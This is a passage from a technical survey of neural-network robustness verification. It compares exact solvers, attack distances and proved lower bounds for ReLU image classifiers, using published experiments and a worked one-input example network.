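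The solver finds the minimum by branch and bound. It first relaxes the problem by allowing each a to take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its minimum can't exceed the true one. The solver then fixes one a at a time to 0 or 1, solves the relaxed problem for each case, and discards any case whose relaxed minimum is no better than an adversarial example it has already found.

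The table shows this for the example network. Because an attack has found a perturbation of size 1.1, the search covers x from −1 to 1.2. The input to the first ReLU then ranges from −1 to 1.2, and the input to the second from −1.4 to 0.8.

| Units fixed so far | Relaxed minimum | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | split on the first unit |
| first active | 1.1 | keep the adversarial example at 1.2 |
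| first inactive | 0.55 | split on the second unit |
| both inactive | no solution | discard |
| first inactive, second active | 0.9 | keep the adversarial example at −0.8 |

The perturbation of size 0.9 is real, and no remaining case can contain a smaller one, so 0.9 is the true distance.

The speed of the search depends heavily on the bounds l and u. If both have the same sign, the ReLU is "stable" (always active or always inactive) and needs no variable a. Tjeng and colleagues compute rough bounds for every unit by interval arithmetic, then use linear programming to tighten them only for units whose sign is still uncertain. On a small convolutional MNIST network, trained to be robust, this took an average of 3.5 seconds per image at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, and for at least half the images the solver did not have to branch. When they calculated the bounds over all valid images instead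 of only those within the radius, the average time rose to 58 seconds, and the number of cases explored rose from about 2 to 650.

Checking for adversarial examples within a fixed radius is much easier than finding the minimum distance. Tjeng and colleagues used fixed radii for their largest networks, which had over 100,000 ReLUs. They also established that, for one MNIST classifier, exactly 4.38% of test images had an adversarial example within an l-infinity radius of 0.1. They report that their program found minimum distances 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex.

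The example network shows the same effect. When we search for the minimum, the initial relaxed problem gives only the trivial lower bound of 0. But if we fix the radius at 0.8 and recompute l and u for that smaller range, the relaxed problem has no solution, because v₁ + 2v₂ cannot exceed 1.0. This proves robustness at radius 0.8 without branching. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) found minimum l1 distances considerably harder to compute than the best attack within a fixed range, and computed them only for its smaller MNIST networks. A good attack makes the minimum easier to compute, because a smaller upper bound narrows the range the solver has to search.

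Some exact methods search only one wrong class for each input. The 2021 paper looks only for inputs that the network assigns to the second-likeliest class. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) computes minimum l-infinity distances to a randomly chosen wrong class for small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, some with only two layers of 40 units. Each distance is exact for the chosen class but only an upper bound on the distance to the closest misclassified input.

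### GeoCert

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, an algorithm that uses the geometry of linear regions instead of a general-purpose solver. Each region is a convex shape whose flat faces either border another region or lie on the decision boundary. GeoCert starts in the region that contains the input, computes the distance from the input to each face and puts the faces in a queue. It then repeatedly removes the closest face. If that face borders another region, GeoCert adds the new region's faces to the queue. If it lies on the decision boundary, GeoCert stops and returns its distance.

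In the example network, the faces are single points.

| Face removed | Distance | Type | Faces left in the queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | border with the middle region | −0.2 (distance 0.3), 1.2 (distance 1.1) |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | border with the left region | −0.8 (distance 0.9), 1.2 (distance 1.1) |
| −0.8 | 0.9 | decision boundary | 1.2 (distance 1.1) |

The boundary point at 1.2, which gradient descent finds, is in the queue from the start. GeoCert never removes it, because a closer boundary point comes first.

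Every distance that GeoCert removes from the queue is a lower bound on the true distance. Inputs in the explored regions keep their original class up to the decision boundary, so a straight line from the input to any adversarial example must reach a face in the queue. The adversarial example is therefore at least as far away as the closest of those faces. In the example, the first removal proves that the true distance is at least 0.1, the second that it is at least 0.3, and the third that it is exactly 0.9. If GeoCert runs out of time, the last distance it removed is still a lower bound. Bisection with a separate solver also leaves a lower bound when it stops early, but Jordan and colleagues note that the standard procedure cannot reuse earlier work when it moves to a new radius.

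The difficulty is that GeoCert has to explore every region that comes within the true distance of the input, and there can be many. Each can have as many faces as the network has ReLUs, and computing the distance to a face requires solving a linear or quadratic program. Jordan and colleagues skip faces farther away than a known adversarial example. They also reorder the queue by adding to each face's distance a lower bound on the distance from that face to the decision boundary. In the example, the margin falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, so half the margin is such a bound. The margin is 1.2 at both 0 and −0.2, so adding 0.6 to the first two distances raises the proved lower bounds from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9.

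Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with mixed-integer programming on 128 images, using two small networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. Both methods returned the same average distances.

| ReLUs | Norm | Average distance | GeoCert | Mixed-integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | l-infinity | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 | l-infinity | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 70 | l2 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
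| 40 | l2 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

These timings are from 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest. GeoCert took longer on the smaller network, so the number of ReLUs is a poor guide to difficulty. On a third network, which had 60 ReLUs and was trained differently, neither method finished within five minutes per image.

GeoCert's lower bounds at the time limit were higher than those from mixed-integer programming. On five randomly chosen images, GeoCert's bounds ranged from 1.36 to 2.50, while the mixed-integer bounds were 1.0 or 2.0. Part of this gap arises because the mixed-integer runs tested only radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. An image robust up to 2.4 would get a bound of 2.0 even if every test finished instantly.

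### Why no solver can be fast on every network

All three methods can take exponential time, and results in complexity theory suggest that this is unavoidable. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius is in NP, because running the network on a proposed example shows whether it is misclassified. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. No efficient algorithm is known for any of them, and finding one would make it possible to solve them all efficiently.

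Katz and colleagues proved that checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius is also NP-complete, in l-infinity and the other usual norms. The theorem covers inputs stored with a fixed number of bits, as images are. Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete. An adversarial example can be checked by running the network on it, but no known method gives short, easily checked evidence of robustness for every network.

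The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "v₁ or v₂ or not v₃", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The proof relies on Marro and Lombardi's observation that ReLU networks can compute such formulas.

Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and every input starts at 0.5, so an l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 contains every combination of true and false. For the clause above, let s = v₁ + v₂ + (1 − v₃). When all the inputs are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − s) is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. But leaving every input at 0.5 gives s = 1.5, which makes every clause appear to be satisfied. We therefore add vⱼ − ReLU(2vⱼ − 1) for each variable, which is 0 when vⱼ is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

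Let the margin be the sum of all these terms. It is positive at the start and reaches zero only at a combination of 0s and 1s that satisfies the formula. Subtracting 0.1 from the margin turns this tie into a clear misclassification without admitting any false solutions. So an adversarial example exists within radius 0.5 exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast solver for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Computing the true distance is at least as hard, because comparing it with 0.5 would show whether the formula has a solution.

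Approximating the distance can be hard too. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true l1 distance for every ReLU network with n neurons. The theorem describes how the factor grows with n and does not give an exact limit for any one size. The proof uses Set Cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element. The l1 norm suits this proof because changing one input coordinate from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the distance, so the distance can count the chosen sets.

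These results do not apply to some classifiers, including linear ones and those with a convex margin function. Marro and Lombardi cite an efficient algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues that either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example for classifiers based on degree-2 polynomials. They also cite efficient exact attacks on classifiers trained on data whose features are statistically independent.

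ReLU networks with very few inputs are manageable as well. By a classical formula that Jordan and colleagues quote, a network with one hidden layer of m units and n inputs has at most this many linear regions:

1 + C(m, 1) + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of m. For 100 units and two inputs this is 5,051, so a solver can check every region. For 100 units and 784 inputs it is 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

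None of this determines how hard the problem is for a typical trained network. The 3-SAT proof uses networks built to encode formulas, and Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they did not consider how likely such networks are to arise in practice. A theorem about average difficulty would need assumptions about the data and the training.

In practice, a network that encodes a moderately sized instance of 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, can be easier to verify than an ordinary image classifier. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four programs solved all 100 networks encoding random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. The same programs failed on many networks trained on ordinary photographs.

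### What complete verifiers could prove in 2026

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example within a fixed radius or proves that none exists. The VNN-COMP competition has compared such programs every year since 2020, though it also admits incomplete ones. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 30 sets of test problems. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not compete that year, but its developers contributed one of the sets.

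The 2026 winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast bounds computed on a graphics processor. For a given radius, it replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines above and below it, then uses these lines to calculate a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the network is robust at that radius. If not, the program splits on an unstable ReLU and computes a new bound for each half. "Alpha" refers to adjusting the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent to improve the bound, and "beta" to a way of including the splits in the calculation. For small networks, alpha-beta-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming.

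The winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. A deliberately simple entrant, which computes the same kind of bounds but never branches, completed 544 proofs. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 problems solved. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The table shows how the results varied by network type. Permitted changes given as fractions are l-infinity radii on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

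| Networks | Size | Permitted change | Time limit | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | ranges of five sensor readings | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 parameters | 1/255 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Robustly trained networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 7 layers | 1/255 to 8/255 | 6 min on average | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 1 to 15, presumably out of 255 | 8 min | 36 of 45 |
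| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million parameters | from one pixel to all of them | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

Progress since Reluplex is clearest on ACAS Xu. Reluplex's original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish, while alpha-beta-CROWN now solves most of the same problems in under three seconds. The table also confirms that network size is a poor guide to difficulty. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16 but only 62% of those for transformers, even though VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters. On the traffic-sign networks, it solved 36 problems, all by finding counterexamples, and no entrant proved any of those networks robust at any of the radii.

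The organisers and contributors choose the problems, so these shares do not describe typical images. For the transformers, they removed images that a simple method could verify or a strong attack could break. For the robustly trained networks, they included a fixed number of problems that alpha-beta-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

The full set from which they drew that last group is a better guide. Alpha-beta-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and timed out on 5.0% of them. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, it proved 66.0% of images robust and timed out on 6.6% for one network, and proved 60.3% robust and timed out on 14.3% for a wider one. The share of robust images is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second, so these runs do not show which is more robust.

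A claimed proof can also be wrong. The competition requires programs to submit counterexamples in a form that others can check, but does not yet require this for proofs. Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the 13 programs for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, including alpha-beta-CROWN, which received one penalty. Another entrant, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer problems were robust, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN could prove. The contributors had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a false claim of robustness on this set could easily go unnoticed. ACT received ten penalties on other sets.

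### From one radius to the minimum

Each VNN-COMP problem fixes the range of inputs in advance, so even a perfect score would not give the true distance for any image. Finding it by bisection takes perhaps ten runs per image, and the hardest are usually those with a radius close to the true distance. At a much smaller radius, a rough bound is enough because the margin stays well above zero, and at a much larger radius, an attack quickly finds an adversarial example. In the example network, the lowest margin is 0.7 at radius 0.4, 0.2 at radius 0.8 and 0.02 at radius 0.89, so a proof at 0.89 needs a bound accurate to within 0.02.

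A time limit therefore tends to stop bisection before the interval is narrow. Suppose a verifier proves the example network robust up to 0.8 but times out at 0.95, and the best attack has found a perturbation of size 1.1. The true distance then lies between 0.8 and 1.1. Reporting either end as the true distance would be wrong, as would counting the timeout as evidence of robustness at 0.95.

Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers run networks with limited precision. The closest adversarial example lies exactly on the decision boundary, where a tiny rounding error can change the answer. Ladner and colleagues therefore had to write a rule that a counterexample meeting the output condition only to within 0.0001 earns full points but does not count as evidence against another program's proof. They warn that how such inputs are classified can depend on the software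 that runs the network.

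## How close attacks come to the proved minimum

On a network small enough for an exact solver, researchers can run an attack and the solver on the same image and compare the two distances. The attack's excess is its distance minus the proved minimum, divided by the minimum. In the one-input example network, gradient descent finds a boundary point at distance 1.1 and the proved minimum is 0.9, so the excess is 22%. Some papers divide by the attack's distance instead, which gives 18% here. The two percentages differ more when the gap is larger. If the minimum is 40% smaller than the attack's distance, the excess is 67%.

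### Carlini-Wagner and Reluplex on the same images

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with Reluplex on a small MNIST network. The network had 24 hidden units in each layer, fewer than 100 in total, and classified 97% of images correctly. They also tested a second version, trained on adversarial examples. For each of 10 test images, they targeted each of the nine wrong digits, which made 90 searches per network and norm. Each search therefore looked for the closest input classified as one chosen digit, which may not be the closest misclassified input. The attack supplied a first adversarial example, and bisection with Reluplex then narrowed the range containing the minimum to less than 0.001.

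| Training | Norm | Searches finished | Mean attack distance | Mean proved minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the reductions in individual searches, so it differs from the reduction in the mean distance. An average reduction of 11.6% corresponds to an excess of about 13%, and a reduction of 6.3% corresponds to an excess of about 7%. Six searches are too few to draw a conclusion about the ordinary network in l1.

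Reluplex finished its search mainly on images close to the decision boundary. On the ordinary network in l-infinity, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished searches and 0.063 for all 90, which implies about 0.078 for the 52 that timed out. For those 52, Reluplex returned only the closest adversarial example it had found so far. Including them lowers the average reduction in distance to 6.0%, but closer examples may exist, so the true average could be much higher.

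More searches finished on the adversarially trained network, even though its distances were larger. Carlini, Katz and colleagues checked whether fewer of its ReLUs switched on or off between the original image and the adversarial example. They found no significant difference and left open why more searches finished.

On the 35 l-infinity searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean proved minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Using the attack alone would have given nearly the same estimate of the improvement, because it overestimated both minimums by a similar proportion. In seven of the searches, however, training brought the closest adversarial example nearer, by 12.8% on average.

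### Why the attack missed closer points

In many searches, the proved minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. The large gaps tended to occur on the same images. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the l-infinity minima for the various targets were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's results. In the most extreme cases, for most targets, gradient descent first moved away from the closest adversarial example and then settled at a worse local minimum.

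Carlini, Katz and colleagues tested this diagnosis by moving the starting point a small step from the original image towards the proved minimum. The same gradient descent algorithm then converged to that minimum, which is good evidence that the original attack had not simply run out of iterations. This is not a practical way to improve the attack, because the direction of the step comes from the solver's answer.

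Random steps did not help significantly. In an image with 784 pixels, a random step is almost perpendicular to the direction of the closest adversarial example, so it brings the input hardly any closer to that example.

Because the average gap was small, they supported a hypothesis by Madry and colleagues that gradient-based attacks are "universal", meaning roughly that other methods would not find much stronger adversarial examples. The averages are consistent with this hypothesis, but the individual gaps of 40% contradict it. An attack can be accurate enough to compare two networks and still badly misestimate the robustness of a particular image.

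### GeoCert's figure of 31.6%

Jordan and colleagues report a larger gap in the Euclidean norm. GeoCert's minima were on average 31.6% smaller than the Carlini-Wagner attack's distances, so the attack's distances were about 46% larger than the minima. The paper gives the 31.6% figure only in the caption to a row of example MNIST digits, without the number of images or the attack's settings.

The 31.6% average probably does not come from Jordan and colleagues' main experiment, a comparison of solvers. They extended that comparison from 128 images in the preprint to 1,000 in the published paper. The mean Euclidean distances fell on both networks, but the 31.6% stayed the same. It may cover only the digits in the picture.

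Poor attack settings could also explain part of the gap. In an appendix to the preprint, Jordan and colleagues observe that once the Carlini-Wagner attack crosses the boundary, it moves straight back towards the original image, which can take many iterations unless the step size is well tuned. They do not report restarting the attack near GeoCert's solutions, so their figure does not show how much of the gap comes from worse local minima and how much from incomplete convergence.

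### A pool of attacks on 18 networks

Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, using 2,241 images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained three architectures in three ways: with standard training, on adversarial examples, and on adversarial examples with an extra penalty and pruning that make the network easier to verify. The 18 networks have about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. Their accuracy was 84% to 96% on MNIST but only 32% to 56% on CIFAR-10, because the networks had to be small enough for the exact solver to handle.

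The pool contained seven methods. Three were the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and the Brendel-Bethge attack. Another three change every pixel according to the sign of its gradient. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step, while the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps. The seventh adds uniform random noise. The sign-based methods and the noise need a fixed radius, so Marro and Lombardi lowered the radius step by step and then used binary search to find the smallest one that worked. For each image they kept the closest adversarial example that any method had found, whatever its class.

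Marro and Lombardi then ran MIPVerify with the pool's result as an upper bound and a two-hour limit on the main run. All the runs together took about 45,000 core-hours. MIPVerify failed to prove a minimum in 11.95% of the MNIST cases and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 cases, and they excluded these from the analysis. The share of excluded cases ranged from zero on the smallest CIFAR-10 architecture to 44% on one ordinarily trained network.

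On the remaining cases, the pool's mean l-infinity distance exceeded the mean proved minimum by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the excess for each method alone, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset. It also gives the share of images for which the method came within 1/255 of the true minimum distance. The smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can store is 1/255.

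| Method | MNIST: excess | MNIST: within 1/255 | CIFAR-10: excess | CIFAR-10: within 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 54% | 20.0% | 80% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 52% | 19.4% | 77% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 48% | 10.7% | 90% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 59% | 509% | 43% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 44% | 6.1% | 95% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 28% | 31.8% | 69% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 1% | 1,207% | 2% |
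| All seven | 4.1% | 80% | 2.2% | 98% |

DeepFool had the smallest excess on CIFAR-10, but four other methods did better on MNIST. The Brendel-Bethge attack came within 1/255 of the minimum more often than any other method on MNIST, but its average excess was 18.5%, so it must have been far off on some of the other images. Removing it from the pool raised the pool's MNIST excess from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other method did.

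The Brendel-Bethge attack's excess of 509% on CIFAR-10 is probably due to its settings, since a faster configuration with fewer but larger steps reduced it to 51%. Marro and Lombardi also ran the whole pool with faster settings, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The pool's excess was then 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, so the extra computation used by the slower settings made little difference.

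Adversarial training increased the pool's excess on all six architectures. The average rose from 3.1% to 5.2% on MNIST and from 1.7% to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, and the largest value for any network was 8.8%. Attacks are therefore slightly less accurate on adversarially trained models, the kind researchers most often use them to evaluate, and slightly overestimate the benefit of the training. On the MNIST architecture with the largest excess, they would overestimate the increase in mean distance by about 4%.

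Marro and Lombardi published the adversarial examples from both the attacks and the solver as a dataset called UG100. Anyone can run a new attack on the same images and networks and compare its distances with the proved minima, without repeating the long solver runs.

### Close distances and predictable distances

Marro and Lombardi also asked how well the pool's distance predicts the true one. For each network they fitted a straight line that estimates the true distance from the pool's distance, and computed

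R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared deviations of the true distances from their mean)

An R² of 1 means the line is exactly right for every image, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the mean. The average R² was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10.

An attack can have a high R² without coming close to the boundary. If an attack always overestimated the distance by 10%, its R² would be 1, and dividing its estimates by 1.1 would give the exact distances. Uniform noise reached an R² of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 despite its excess of 1,207%. R² also summarises the whole set, so it can be high even when the errors on a few images are large.

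### Why the figures differ

The excess was lower in 2023 (2% to 4%) than in 2017 (13%) mostly because the later experiment used more attacks. When Marro and Lombardi used the Carlini-Wagner attack alone, its excess on MNIST was 17.5%, higher than in the 2017 experiment. Using three attacks together (Carlini-Wagner, Brendel-Bethge and PGD) reduced the excess to 4.7%.

The size of the excess also depends on how it is averaged. Marro and Lombardi compare mean distances, which gives more weight to images far from the boundary. Calculated this way, the excess for the 2017 searches in l-infinity is 10.5% on the ordinary network and 9% on the adversarially trained one, instead of 13%.

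The searches also had different goals, since the attack in the 2017 experiment had to reach a particular digit, while Marro and Lombardi accepted any wrong class. In their search, a poor result for one class did no harm if the attack found a closer boundary with another. Accepting any wrong class helps less if an attack does badly for most classes on the same image, as it did for the digit 9.

It is unclear whether attacks do worse in the Euclidean norm, because the only figure for that norm, the 31.6% from GeoCert, has an uncertain basis.

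Solver failures could bias all the averages downwards, because an image that is hard for the solver may also be hard for the attacks. If the pool's excess were 20% on the CIFAR-10 cases that MIPVerify left unproved, including them would raise the average from 2.2% to about 5%. Nobody knows the actual figure, because calculating it would require the missing minima.

### A fixed-radius comparison from 2026

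Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, compared PGD with mixed-integer programming on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They measured the lowest margin within a fixed l-infinity radius, not the distance to the boundary. PGD found an adversarial example for 21 images at radius 0.01 and for 42 at radius 0.03. Its margins at those radii averaged 0.17 and 0.20 above the solver's.

PGD ran for an average of only 0.002 seconds per image, so this result is weak evidence of how well it can do. These gaps in margin also don't translate directly into distances. In the one-input network at radius 1.0, gradient descent stops at a margin of 0.1 while the lowest margin is −0.2. That gap of 0.3 is not enough to work out that the closest boundary point is at distance 0.9. Many of the solver's runs also reached their limit of 2,500 seconds, so some of the reference margins may not be proved minima.

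E-Globe's own search for a low margin came much closer, with average gaps of 0.0005 and 0.003. It writes the input of each uncertain ReLU as p − q and the output as p, where p and q are nonnegative and their product is zero. This reproduces the ReLU exactly and lets a general nonlinear solver search over the pixels and hidden units together. This solver also finds only local minima. On ten MNIST images, its average gap grew from 0.0004 at radius 0.01 to 0.43 at radius 0.1. Li and colleagues therefore pair it with proved lower bounds, which limit how far the result can be from the global minimum.

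### What remains unknown about large models

Fifteen of the 18 networks in UG100 have a single hidden layer, and the other three have two. Results on them may not carry over to deep networks, where the gradient changes more on the way to the boundary. DeepFool's excess, for example, was 6.1% in l-infinity on the small CIFAR-10 networks, but on the 28-layer WRN-28-10 its typical Euclidean perturbation was about twice SuperDeepFool's, so its excess there was about 100% or more.

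For large models, Scionis and colleagues compare each attack with the best result from a pool of attacks, because no solver can compute the true distance. If every attack in the pool misses the closest point, the miss goes undetected. The UG100 results show that a pool can stop improving before it reaches the minimum. On MNIST, four methods together had an excess of 4.4%, adding a fifth reduced it to 4.1%, and adding the last two did not change it. The last two were the weakest methods, so adding a different one might have helped, but agreement among attacks is not evidence that they have found the global minimum.

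### Attacks as robustness checks

Marro and Lombardi propose a defense called Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on every input to a deployed classifier before accepting the classification. If the attack finds an adversarial example within a chosen radius ε, the system flags the input and can pass it to a person or to a slower, more robust model.

If the attack is an exact solver, this check stops every adversarial example made by a change of size ε or less. If such a change turns an input x into a misclassified input x′, then x is within ε of x′ and has a different class, so the check on x′ is certain to find an adversarial example.

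In the one-input network with ε = 0.2, the input 0.1 passes the check because the closest boundary point is 0.9 away. An attacker who moves it to −0.85 changes the class, but the new input is only 0.05 from the boundary, so the system flags it. To avoid this, the attacker has to move the input beyond −1.0, which raises the necessary change from 0.9 to 1.1.

To get past the check with a change larger than ε, an attacker needs a misclassified input that has no adversarial example within ε of it. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such an input exists is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that theorists believe is strictly harder than NP. This is a worst-case result, but they expect the task to be easy in practice if the permitted change is much larger than ε.

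An exact solver is far too slow to check every input, so a practical version would use ordinary attacks. These can prove that an input is close to the boundary, but a failed attack does not prove that it is far away.

Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting the attack's distances with a fitted line. They fitted one version so that only 1% of images would have a true distance below the line. On images left out of the fitting, the actual share was between 0.9% and 1.2% for all 18 networks with the stronger settings, so the line is an approximate lower bound that fails for about 1% of similar images. With the faster settings, the share averaged about 4% on one network.

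Such a line cannot identify images where the attack went to the wrong part of the boundary. In the one-input network, the input 0.1 should be flagged at ε = 1.0 because its true distance is 0.9. Gradient descent returns 1.1. Dividing by 1.04 to remove an average excess of 4% gives 1.06, which is still above ε, so the input still passes.

Fitting the line also requires exact distances for the same network, which are available only for small networks. The test images were ordinary photographs and digits, whereas a defence has to handle inputs that an attacker has chosen. An attacker who knows which attack the system runs can look for inputs on which that attack does badly. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their results may not hold for other inputs or for models with other defences.

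## Lower bounds where the exact distance is out of reach

For most image classifiers in practical use, nobody can compute the true distance. A lower bound takes less computation to prove, and it limits how far an attack's result can be from the global minimum. In the one-input example network, with input 0.1, the attack's distance is 1.1 and the proved bound is 0.55, so the attack's distance exceeds the true distance by at most 1.1 / 0.55 − 1, or 100%. When the attack's distance equals the bound, the attack has found the global minimum. When the gap is wide, the attack may have stopped at a poor local minimum, or the bound may be well below the true distance. Both are true in the example, where the true distance is 0.9.

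### Dividing the margin by the greatest slope

A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. A margin with this property needs a distance of at least g(x) / K to fall to zero, so

true distance ≥ g(x) / K

This is the argument that gave 0.55 for the example network.

With several classes, K usually limits how fast the whole list of scores can change. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Euclidean bound is then the margin divided by √2·K. The √2 appears because moving the list by a distance of 1 can raise one score by 0.71 and lower another by 0.71, which changes their difference by 1.41. The factor is 2 in l-infinity and 1 in l1.

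The greatest slope of a deep network is hard to find. It is easier to compute the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector and multiply these factors together. In the example, the first layer turns x into x and −x − 0.2, which stretches by √2. The second layer has weights −1 and −2, which stretch by up to √5. The product is 3.16, which lowers the bound from 0.55 to 0.35. The product is too large because the first layer moves its two outputs in opposite directions, while the second layer's output changes most when both move in the same direction.

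This error compounds with depth. Weng and colleagues found that bounds of this kind were close to zero for deep networks, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, call numerical bounds on standard pretrained networks vacuous. Calculating K more accurately would help only to a limited extent, because ordinary networks are steep. Brau, Piras and colleagues plot one case in which a ResNet-56's margin on a CIFAR-10 image falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so any valid K for that network must be at least about 146.

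The greatest slope may also occur too far from the input to affect the distance. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore use K_R, the greatest slope within some radius R of the input, and prove that the true distance is at least the smaller of R and g(x) / K_R. For the example network at x = 0.8, the margin is 0.4 and the global slope is 2, so the global bound is 0.2. The slope never exceeds 1 within 0.5 of that input, so the local bound is 0.4, which is the exact distance. At x = 0.1 the local bound is no better than the global one, because any R above 0.3 includes the steeper part on the left.

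K has to be a proven upper limit on the slope. The slope at x = 0.1 is 1, and using it as K would give a false "lower bound" of 1.1. The CLEVER score has this weakness because it estimates the greatest slope from samples.

A Lipschitz constant can also support a search over a grid. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) proves that if the margin at every grid point is large enough to rule out a change of class within half a grid step, the closest adversarial grid point gives the true distance to within half a step. With a spacing of 0.1 in the example, every grid point from −0.7 to 1.0 has a margin of at least 0.2, and 0.1 would be enough. The next point on the left, −0.8, is on the boundary, so the true distance lies between 0.85 and 0.9. The obstacle is the number of grid points, which is already about 10²³⁶ for a 28-by-28 image with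 two levels per pixel.

### Interval bounds

Interval bounds give a range for every unit in the network, computed layer by layer. If each input to a linear layer lies within h of a central value c, the layer's outputs lie within |W|h of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights and b is the bias. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. If the range of the margin at the last layer is entirely positive, no adversarial example exists within the radius used to set the input ranges.

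In the example, at a radius r above 0.3, the first unit outputs at most 0.1 + r and the second at most r − 0.3. The margin is therefore at least

1.2 − (0.1 + r) − 2(r − 0.3) = 1.7 − 3r

which stays positive up to r = 0.567. The loss comes from treating the two units as independent. The first reaches its maximum only at the right-hand end of the range and the second only at the left-hand end, but the calculation adds both maxima together. In the same way, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2 when x lies between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0.

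This error can recur at every further layer, so the ranges in an ordinary deep network soon become too wide to be useful. Training can keep them narrow. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods for provable robustness, trained an MNIST network with interval bounds. The network classified 98.6% of test images correctly and was provably robust on 93.8% at an l-infinity radius of 0.3.

### Linear relaxation of ReLUs

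Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. In Fast-Lin, the method that Weng and colleagues introduced, a ReLU whose input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u lies between two parallel lines:

u / (u − l) × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u / (u − l) × (z − l)

The upper line is exact at both ends of the range, and the lower line passes through the origin. Stable units need no approximation.

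To bound the margin from below, Fast-Lin uses the upper line for each unit whose output lowers the margin and the lower line for each unit whose output raises it. It makes these substitutions backwards from the last layer, multiplying by one weight matrix at a time, until a single linear function a · x + b remains that is never above the margin within the ball. The formula for linear classifiers then gives

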